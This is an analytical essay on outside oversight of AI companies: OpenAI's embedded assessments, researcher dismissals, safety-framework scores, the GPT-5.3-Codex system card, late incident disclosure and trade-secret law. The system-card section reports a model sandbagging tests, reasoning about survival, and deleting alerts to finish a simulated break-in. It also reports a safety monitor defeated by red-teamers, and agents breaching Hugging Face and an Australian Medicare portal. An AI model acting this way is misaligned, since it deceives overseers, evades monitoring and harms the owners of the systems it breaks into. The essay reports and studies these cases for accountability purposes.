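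The terms of OpenAI's next round of assessments suggest that the company still holds most of the power. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one of them.

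Critics noticed that the terms did not match the promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what the investigators look at. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

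In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap is more serious than the lack of access to messages if outside checks are meant to enforce voluntary codes. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

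OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and training data. This is much more than a published model report offers.

Evaluators' main defence is the right to tell the public how their work was limited. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring complaints to that committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months, with a similar right to explain the conditions of its work. Under the terms quoted by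 thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These rights let readers discount a weak assessment, but they don't require the company to give more access.

Brundage and colleagues propose changing the relationship between companies and their auditors. They want standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want new ways of paying for audits and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Government buyers could create demand by requiring audits of the AI they purchase. But participation has to be wide, because otherwise careless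 companies can save money by skipping the audits that careful companies pay for. The September accord with the White House lets the companies choose their auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation.

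Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. In a letter reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

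OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It says the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to a press report quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct involved more than sharing information with an outside organisation.

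OpenAI didn't give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that lets evaluators in must be able to punish staff who pass on secrets without permission. But an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe. California's SB 53 offers limited help because its whistleblower protection doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

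The November agreements set clearer rules, and some of them may discourage frank conversations. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo's team, though Apollo can ask to speak to others. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so someone who wanted to tell an evaluator about a hidden problem would have to let the company know first.

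## What readers can learn from published AI safety documents

Few people will get the kind of access to a company's staff and records that METR and Apollo had at OpenAI. Everyone else has to rely on what companies publish: safety frameworks, reports on individual models (often called system cards) and sometimes accounts of what went wrong. Researchers have scored these documents several times, usually with discouraging results. But a low score can mean that a company does little or merely that it publishes little, and the main studies don't show which.

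### What the scores measure

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for every score so that others could check it. They work for SaferAI, which had already published similar ratings. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

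Those industries have had decades of accidents to learn from, so the low scores are not very surprising. A more useful comparison is with an imaginary company that copied the best existing framework on every criterion, which would score 54%. The typical company could triple its score by promising only things that at least one competitor has already promised. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

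Vague wording is probably the worst problem for an outside reader. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for a critic to show that a company broke a commitment. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The EU code now requires a log of changes with every framework update, but companies don't have to include the log in the public summary.

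Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, and they warn that companies may not act as they have written. They conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for companies' own risk management than for outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), scores sixteen companies on eight commitments, which seven of them made in July 2023 and the other nine made later. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for public evidence from before the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

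Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company therefore scores zero for a promise it keeps but doesn't write about, and scores a point for a well-described programme even if the programme doesn't work. The results on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, are particularly hard to interpret. Some of these companies may guard their models badly, some may sensibly withhold details that could help thieves, and some hardly develop models at all.

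So the study measures how much evidence companies offer that they keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. They recommend that future commitments require companies to publish what they did in a form that others can verify.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to measure what companies disclose, not how they behave. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on the economy. The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

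The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the decline. The 2025 index covered new companies, added indicators and set stricter standards for several old ones, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Six companies also had no transparency report of their own, so the researchers collected the information themselves. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

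The index also shows that companies usually publish some test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and on a test of safe behaviour that would make it look safer than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy.

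Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on the index than those that didn't, mostly because they published more about things like their usage policies. This doesn't show that the code made them more open, since it had existed for only a few months.

### The missing review of the EU summaries

Nobody seems to have scored the summaries that companies publish under Measure 10.2. The closest study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), compared the third draft of the code, not the final version, with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is evidence against the complaint that the code demanded unheard-of things, but a passage can be relevant without satisfying a measure, and they stress that they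 did not judge compliance. A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, names eight companies but lists frameworks for only five. It sets these frameworks beside measures from the final code, so it too deals with what companies have written.

A reviewer would have trouble deciding which documents to score. Companies may publish nothing about "similarly safe or safer" models, and the code doesn't require them to label a document as their summary under Measure 10.2. A company's ordinary system card may be the only document available.

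### One system card against Measure 7.3

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a good document to check against the EU code, because it is long, fairly frank and led to a public dispute. It describes a coding model released in February 2026, the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI has signed the code but doesn't mention it in the card. It calls the part about cyber safeguards a "public summary" of an internal report. OpenAI says that report contained details unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers.

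Outsiders can't compare the card with that internal report, but they can check it against Measure 7.3, which lists much of what the AI Office must receive about a model, and see which kinds of information OpenAI also gave the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the measure in full.

| Measure 7.3 requires | In the public card | Not in the public card |
|---|---|---|
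| Test methods and results | Tools, number of attempts, treatment of refusals, experts' scores on several biology tests | Most of the test tasks themselves |
| At least five random samples from each relevant test | A few episodes that OpenAI chose to describe | The random samples |
| Access and resources for testers | Conditions for several outside testers | Time and resources for OpenAI's own testers |
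| Estimates of risk, with and without safeguards | Types of attack, and a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient | An estimate of the remaining risk |
| Safeguards and their limitations | Detailed descriptions, failure rates and a list of remaining weaknesses | Details that could help attackers |
| Security against theft | A general list of methods | Which attackers the security should be able to stop |
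| Development over the next six months | Some planned improvements in safety work | Plans for the model itself |

OpenAI published many findings that reflect poorly on its model and one of its safeguards, which suggests it wasn't only trying to reassure people. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the safeguard, an AI monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. They found six methods that defeated it on every example they were given, and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own method in about ten hours. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous requests and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. Apollo Research reported that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on tests of its knowledge, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival".

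Readers can also find reasons to discount the results. The 3,526 hours of attacks used earlier models, possibly because GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't ready. OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times during the campaign. It ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one hacking benchmark because of technical problems. In another test, it counted a simulated attack as a pass if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a pass doesn't show how often the model succeeded.

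The lack of random samples matters because OpenAI chose which episodes to describe. In one simulated break-in, the model set off alarms that stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model kept trying similar tricks. The episode is alarming, but a reader can't tell how often the model behaved like this. A handful of random transcripts would give a rough idea.

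The card gives even less detail on safety margins, which a company must report to the AI Office under Measure 7.2. OpenAI considers the risk of undiscovered ways around its safeguards "sufficiently minimized", because such methods are hard to find and people who use them may still be caught. It doesn't estimate the remaining risk, or how much weaker the safeguards could turn out to be before it would change that judgment.

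OpenAI also gives a conclusion from its monitoring without the results. By February it had monitored internal use of such models for five months, and it thought the evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment, which here means acting against its developer's intentions. But it didn't publish how many sessions it checked, how many triggered an alert or what the alerts turned out to be. A count of alerts would be of little use to an attacker, so the security reason OpenAI gives for shortening its internal report doesn't obviously apply.

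The passage on security against theft is general, and it refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025. This is a small mistake, but it suggests that OpenAI copied the passage from an older card rather than writing it for the new model.

### What "below threshold" can hide

OpenAI's card is much more detailed than Measure 10.2 requires. A company could satisfy that measure with a high-level description of its results, which can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows.

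Suppose a company tests a model on 50 tasks that would be useful in a cyberattack. Its framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can complete 50% of such tasks. The model completes 20, or 40%, and the public summary describes the result as "below threshold".

The statement is true, but the 50 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might ask for. On a different set of 50, the same model might complete 17 or 24. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. One common version, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of tasks *n*, and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

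- midpoint = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- distance to either end = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 50, the midpoint is about 0.41 and the distance about 0.13, so the interval runs from 28% to 54%, which includes the company's limit of 50%. A model that could complete half of all such tasks would complete 20 or fewer out of 50 about one time in ten.

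This doesn't show that the model is over the limit, and 40% is still the best single estimate. But the company can't be confident that the model is under the limit, and readers of the summary can't see this uncertainty. If the model had completed 40 tasks out of 100, the interval would have run from 31% to just under 50%, and "below threshold" would have been a much safer claim.

The full report would contain the counts, so an official at the AI Office could do this calculation quickly. It would also explain how the company ran the test, which can matter more than the statistics. If five of the model's 30 failures happened because the testing software crashed, and the model would otherwise have completed those tasks, its score would have been 25 out of 50, exactly at the limit. The interval doesn't account for such errors.

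Even the full report might not reveal the crashes. If the company drew five of the 50 attempts at random as samples, the chance of including at least one of the five crashed attempts would be only 42%. Measure 7.3 partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office request more samples, but only if someone there thinks to ask.

The public summary could include the most important facts in one line: 20 of 50 tasks were completed, the 95% interval for the completion rate is 28% to 54%, and the limit is 50%. Attackers would learn nothing about the tasks from it.

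OpenAI faced a similar doubt in February. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out. A watchdog noticed that OpenAI was less cautious about "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on a comparison of OpenAI's framework with the model's system card. The framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

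OpenAI replied that it had worded the framework ambiguously and had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had explained this in a note in the same card that announced the model. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

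The card contains evidence against OpenAI's position as well as for it. OpenAI admits that it has no robust way to test long-range autonomy and no firm threshold for it. It also writes that the model's results in simulated attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. The improved autonomy may still fall short of what OpenAI had in mind, but a reader can't check this without a threshold.

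The card leaves little doubt about what OpenAI had done about the safeguards. The company writes that its monitoring of internal use worked "asynchronously", meaning that it checked the model's actions afterwards and couldn't stop them. It adds that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. The argument was therefore mainly about what OpenAI had promised. Critics could raise that question from the published documents but couldn't settle it, because only OpenAI knew what it had meant by what it wrote.

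Five months later, the attack on Hugging Face reopened the dispute. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The attack involved newer and more capable models, so it doesn't prove that he was right in February. But it makes OpenAI's narrow reading of its rule look like a poor choice, since the company still had a serious problem with the internal use of its models.

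Critics also cited the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan that the Hugging Face attack seemed to qualify. But Johnston conceded that the wording was again ambiguous, because another part of the definition requires previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

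In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Some readers had spotted weaknesses in the framework well before this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier revision, argued that the document wasn't "much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

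Readers can also learn how a company defines its terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm, in a footnote, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone who read only the word "severe" in a summary would probably imagine far less harm than OpenAI means.

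### Incidents that the public learned about late

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card because both were public. Nobody could make a similar comparison for the incidents OpenAI's agents caused in the spring and summer of 2026, because the public didn't yet know about them.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 19 cases of agent misbehaviour that OpenAI has published | May and June 2026 | OpenAI had published all 19 by 16 October |
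| Breach of an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | The Australian government was not told until September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it that month; OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |

The count of 19 comes from Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The Medicare dates are from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which also reports that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's lawsuit likewise alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK.

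OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, far more than the 19 cases it has published. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The 80 cases are not confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK points out. Some may have been harmless, and the two lists may use different definitions, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI hid about 60 attacks. But outsiders can't tell which cases were serious without descriptions of them. Bonta argues in the complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the extent of its violations unknown, the Associated Press reports.

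Late disclosure doesn't prove concealment, because a company may itself have learned of an incident late. OpenAI says it learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack only afterwards. It may have discovered other incidents late too, which would suggest poor monitoring rather than dishonesty. Readers of its published documents would have been equally uninformed whether OpenAI was unaware of an incident or concealing it.

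System cards are badly suited to reporting such events. A company writes one when it releases a model, and describes the version that customers will use. The Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and for the test OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Even an honest card for the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have covered that combination. The EU code partly solves this problem for the regulator, because it can require a company to update its model report after a serious incident or even a near miss, but the public summary could stay out of date for months.

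OpenAI's February card contained some warning signs. A close reader could learn that a model had exploited flaws in its test environment, deleted alerts and kept trying after engineers had closed the loophole. They could also learn that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use couldn't stop an agent while it was acting. California now calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", in a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is speaking with hindsight and wants to win its lawsuit, but the card gives its claim some support.

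The owners of a particular computer system couldn't learn from the card that an agent had got into it. They needed to know quickly so that they could close the gap, check what the agent had copied and warn anyone whose data it had seen. Australia's government had to wait at least two months for that information, which even a very detailed summary of test results would not have included.

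## How much of a safety file is really a trade secret

OpenAI withheld part of its internal report on GPT-5.3-Codex because the details could help attackers. Other companies cite trade secrets, and the EU code lets them remove "sensitive commercial information", a term that could cover almost anything they prefer to keep private. Withholding details for security protects potential victims of attacks, while trade secrecy protects the company from competitors, though people often treat the two reasons as one.

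A rival that reads about a new training method can copy it without paying for the research. An attacker who reads how a safeguard works could hurt people who have no connection with the company. A report can also contain an employee's personal details, or facts that a government keeps secret for national security, and by withholding these the company protects someone else's interest.

How long information should be withheld also depends on why it is sensitive. A trade secret loses value as competitors make the same discovery, so a company can often publish it later. A flaw in a safeguard stays dangerous until somebody fixes it, so the details may need to be withheld until then. People's names can stay redacted permanently, usually without making the report less useful.

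Companies also worry that customers will read a bad test result and go elsewhere. That would be a loss, but it wouldn't involve anyone copying the company's work or using the file in an attack.

### A model report, item by item

The table gives rough answers for eight things that a model report may contain.

| Part of the report | Who could misuse it | What would remove most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
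| Architecture | Rivals | Delay, or a general description |
| Training compute | Rivals | A broad range |
| Test questions | Developers who train on the answers; attackers, if the test is about weapons | Publishing harmless questions once the company stops using them |
| Scores | Rivals, before launch | Waiting until launch |
| Risk limits | Hardly anyone | Usually no cuts needed |
| Safeguard design | Attackers, and sometimes rivals | Publishing failure rates but not methods of attack |
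| Staffing | Recruiters, and people who want to harass or bribe staff | Numbers and job titles instead of names |
| Incident facts | Attackers, until the company closes the gap | A short delay, and cutting victims' names and technical details |

Architecture is probably the strongest candidate for a trade secret. A design that halves computing costs would be very valuable to a competitor. Few safety questions depend on the design. One that does is whether people can read the model's reasoning before it acts, and a company can answer that without publishing the design itself.

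Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is less revealing on its own, but a rival who also knows the model's test scores can estimate how efficient the company's methods are. If the company gives only a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, readers still learn that the model is above California's threshold, but the rival's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The providers who commented on the EU code suggested something similar for a model's size.

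Keeping test questions secret protects the test as well as the company, because the next model may train on any that are online. A company can still publish a few harmless examples and explain how experts wrote and graded the rest. Delaying publication doesn't make questions about weapons safe to release, because they may be as useful to an attacker in five years as they are now. Readers have to rely on a regulator or an outside evaluator to check those questions.

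A model's test scores are much less sensitive once the model is on sale, because rivals can test it themselves. They usually can't test the version with the fewest safeguards, but learning that this version completed 20 of 50 hacking tasks wouldn't help them build a better model. Attackers might learn from published scores which model is best at hacking, though they could also find out by trying several.

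A risk limit seems hard to misuse unless it describes a step in making a weapon. If a rival copied a strict limit, the public would benefit. California already requires large developers to publish their limits.

Disclosing details of safeguards requires more care. OpenAI's February card gave the share of dangerous requests that its monitor caught but did not explain the six methods that defeated the monitor, which seems like about the right level of detail. A company can describe an attack method once it and any other affected companies have fixed the flaw. Some weaknesses have no known fix, and companies may have to withhold the methods that exploit them indefinitely.

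Readers may want to know how many people work on safety, how long they had for their tests and who could have stopped the launch. AI companies compete fiercely for staff, but a published count of safety staff is surely worth less to a rival than what those employees know. xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there, accusing OpenAI of encouraging new hires to steal source code and other secrets. In June, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time because asking new employees about their past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

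Incident reports can contain all three kinds of sensitive material. A report on a break-in might reveal an unfixed security flaw, the name of a person whose records an AI agent copied, and evidence the police need. Within days or weeks, the company can usually publish the date, the type of system, the harm and how it discovered the incident, but no trade secret justifies making the owner of an affected system wait that long.

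### What Exemption 4 covers

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets any person, American or not, ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency may refuse if one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". The second category is much broader than trade secrets, so it can protect information that doesn't meet the EU's three-part definition of a trade secret.

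For 45 years most disputes were about whether information was "confidential". In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *National Parks* that commercial information was confidential only if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or to do "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company that had supplied it. Other courts adopted versions of this test. Under the test, a company that wanted to keep a safety result secret would have had to explain how a competitor could use that result.

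The Supreme Court abandoned the test in 2019, in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the programme took in food-stamp payments each year. The department released the shops' names and addresses but not the amounts. After a trial, a judge found that grocers competed fiercely and that publishing the amounts could do them some harm. But the judge wasn't convinced that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department accepted the ruling, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, appealed in its place.

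Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that the harm test had no basis in the words of the statute. In 1966, "confidential" meant private or secret. He wrote that information is confidential at least if it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The grocers met both conditions. He left open whether information can be confidential without that assurance. The dissenting justices would have required proof of some harm, though not necessarily substantial harm.

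Before the 2019 ruling, a company had to show what would happen if the agency released its information. Now it mainly has to show that it has kept the information private, which it can do as easily for an embarrassing test result as for a valuable formula.

### Why voluntary reports are so well protected

Companies that volunteered information already had this advantage. In *Critical Mass* (1992), a campaign group wanted safety reports that an association of nuclear power companies had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The D.C. Circuit kept the harm test for documents that companies had to hand over, but held that information given voluntarily was confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public.

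The practical argument for this rule is that a company can stop volunteering information if the government publishes it. Gorsuch said that companies may need assurances before they cooperate with federal programmes and supply vital information. He saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for voluntary and compulsory documents, so compulsory documents now get much of the same protection. Voluntary documents may still be slightly safer, because an agency that can't demand a document has more reason to promise secrecy in return for it.

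### The foreseeable-harm rule

Congress had meanwhile made harm relevant again through the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits release. When an agency can't release a whole document, it must also consider releasing part of it and take reasonable steps to separate out that part. The Supreme Court didn't apply the harm requirement because the *Argus Leader* had made its request before the act passed.

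The wording leaves room for argument about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that it protects the company's commercial or financial interests rather than secrecy itself. If it protected secrecy itself, every release would harm that interest and the rule would add nothing. An agency that follows *Seife* must explain how release would damage the company's business, which is still easier than proving substantial competitive harm.

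An agency can also try to avoid the rule by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the release. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority.

### A safety report in a federal agency's files

Suppose a company voluntarily gives the Commerce Department its full report on a new model, and a reporter requests a copy the week after launch. The department could probably easily show that the information is commercial, since courts read the word broadly and the company wrote the report to sell a product. Exemption 4 also requires that the information come from outside the government, so it wouldn't normally cover the results of officials' own tests on the model, except where these revealed something the company had told them in confidence.

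The department would then compare the report with what the company had already published. Anything in the public system card is no longer private, but a result the company left out is harder to classify. OpenAI has published failure rates for one of its safeguards, so it might struggle to show that it customarily keeps such figures private. A company that had never published a failure rate could show this easily. The test therefore gives companies a reason to withhold such figures consistently.

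The reporter might also ask what the government promised the company. The White House hasn't released its framework for early access to models, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a promise of confidentiality. If it does, the company meets both conditions that the grocers met.

The 2016 foreseeable-harm rule gives the reporter another chance, because it applies to each piece of information separately. The department could easily explain how a rival would use an unpublished architecture, but it would have more difficulty explaining how a rival would use a risk limit, or a score for a model that anyone can already test. The company might reply that customers would leave if they saw the score, and the phrase "commercial or financial interests" may be broad enough to include lost sales. Courts would have to decide whether the rule covers harm from customers' reactions as well as harm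 from competitors' use of the information.

FOIA has exemptions for classified information, personal privacy and some law-enforcement records, but no general exemption for information that criminals could exploit. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base. A company's description of its safeguards would probably still stay secret as confidential commercial information. That protection would apply because the company had kept the description private, regardless of the danger that releasing it would pose to the public.

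The reporter would probably receive the passages that match the system card and perhaps a few extra figures. The department could release more about its own work, much as the Department of Agriculture released the shops' names while contesting the disclosure of their sales figures. For example, it could list the models for which it had received reports. The public would learn something useful about the scheme, and a company that had already announced its participation would have little reason to object.

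### When publication counts as taking property

Exemption 4 applies when someone asks an agency for a document. A legislature can go further and order publication, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case applying this rule to trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. In 1978 Congress opened most such data to the public. Anyone who qualified could see the aims, methods and results of tests on a registered pesticide, even if this information included trade secrets. But the EPA had to withhold manufacturing processes and certain details of the inert ingredients, unless disclosure was necessary to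 prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

Congress also protected companies from rivals who might profit from the data. The EPA couldn't give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. For new active ingredients, competitors needed the owner's permission to rely on the data in their own applications for the first ten years. Competitors could use most other data sooner, but they had to offer to pay for any use during the first 15 years. Food regulators already made a similar distinction. Lee (1984) pointed out in the government's brief that the safety data companies submitted on food additives were public.

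This arrangement would only partly suit AI. A pesticide company needs the EPA's permission to sell its product, so the EPA can stop it from relying on someone else's tests. AI developers need no such permission, and a competitor who learned a training method from a published report could use it. The distinction between results and manufacturing processes applies better to AI. An AI law could make the scores, test methods and observed failures public and keep the architecture and training method secret.

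Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that a company loses this property once others may see or use the secret. Whether publication amounted to a taking depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

- Before 22 October 1972, pesticide law didn't mention the disclosure of safety data. Nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy, so publication would not be a taking.
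- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law promised to protect them. Publishing those data could be a taking.
- After 30 September 1978, the law warned companies that the EPA could publish their safety data. Monsanto could hardly complain if it submitted data on those terms in order to sell its products.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She pointed out that the Trade Secrets Act already made disclosure a crime, and that officials had kept such data confidential as a matter of policy, so Monsanto had good reason to expect secrecy.

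Even for the middle period, Monsanto couldn't stop publication. It could only sue for compensation afterwards.

The lower court thought publication served no purpose, because the EPA's approval and the label gave the public all the assurance it needed. Supporters of confidential reporting make much the same argument about AI. The Supreme Court replied that Congress decides how much disclosure is best. It added that publication provides a check on the EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks specific to how they use a product.

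In a footnote, the court also addressed the fear of losing customers. If published data show that a pesticide has harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses money because buyers value its product less. It has not lost an edge over its competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret. The same reasoning should apply to an AI company whose published test results frighten customers away. The ruling was about compensation, not FOIA, but it would help a reporter argue that lost sales are the wrong kind of harm.

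For AI, the timing of a publication law could matter more than what it covers. If Congress warned companies now that it would publish the safety results they submit from next year, the companies would have little ground to claim compensation. If officials promised secrecy in return for early access to models, and Congress later ordered publication of the files submitted under that promise, the government might have to pay. Officials who may want to publish later should be careful about promising secrecy now.

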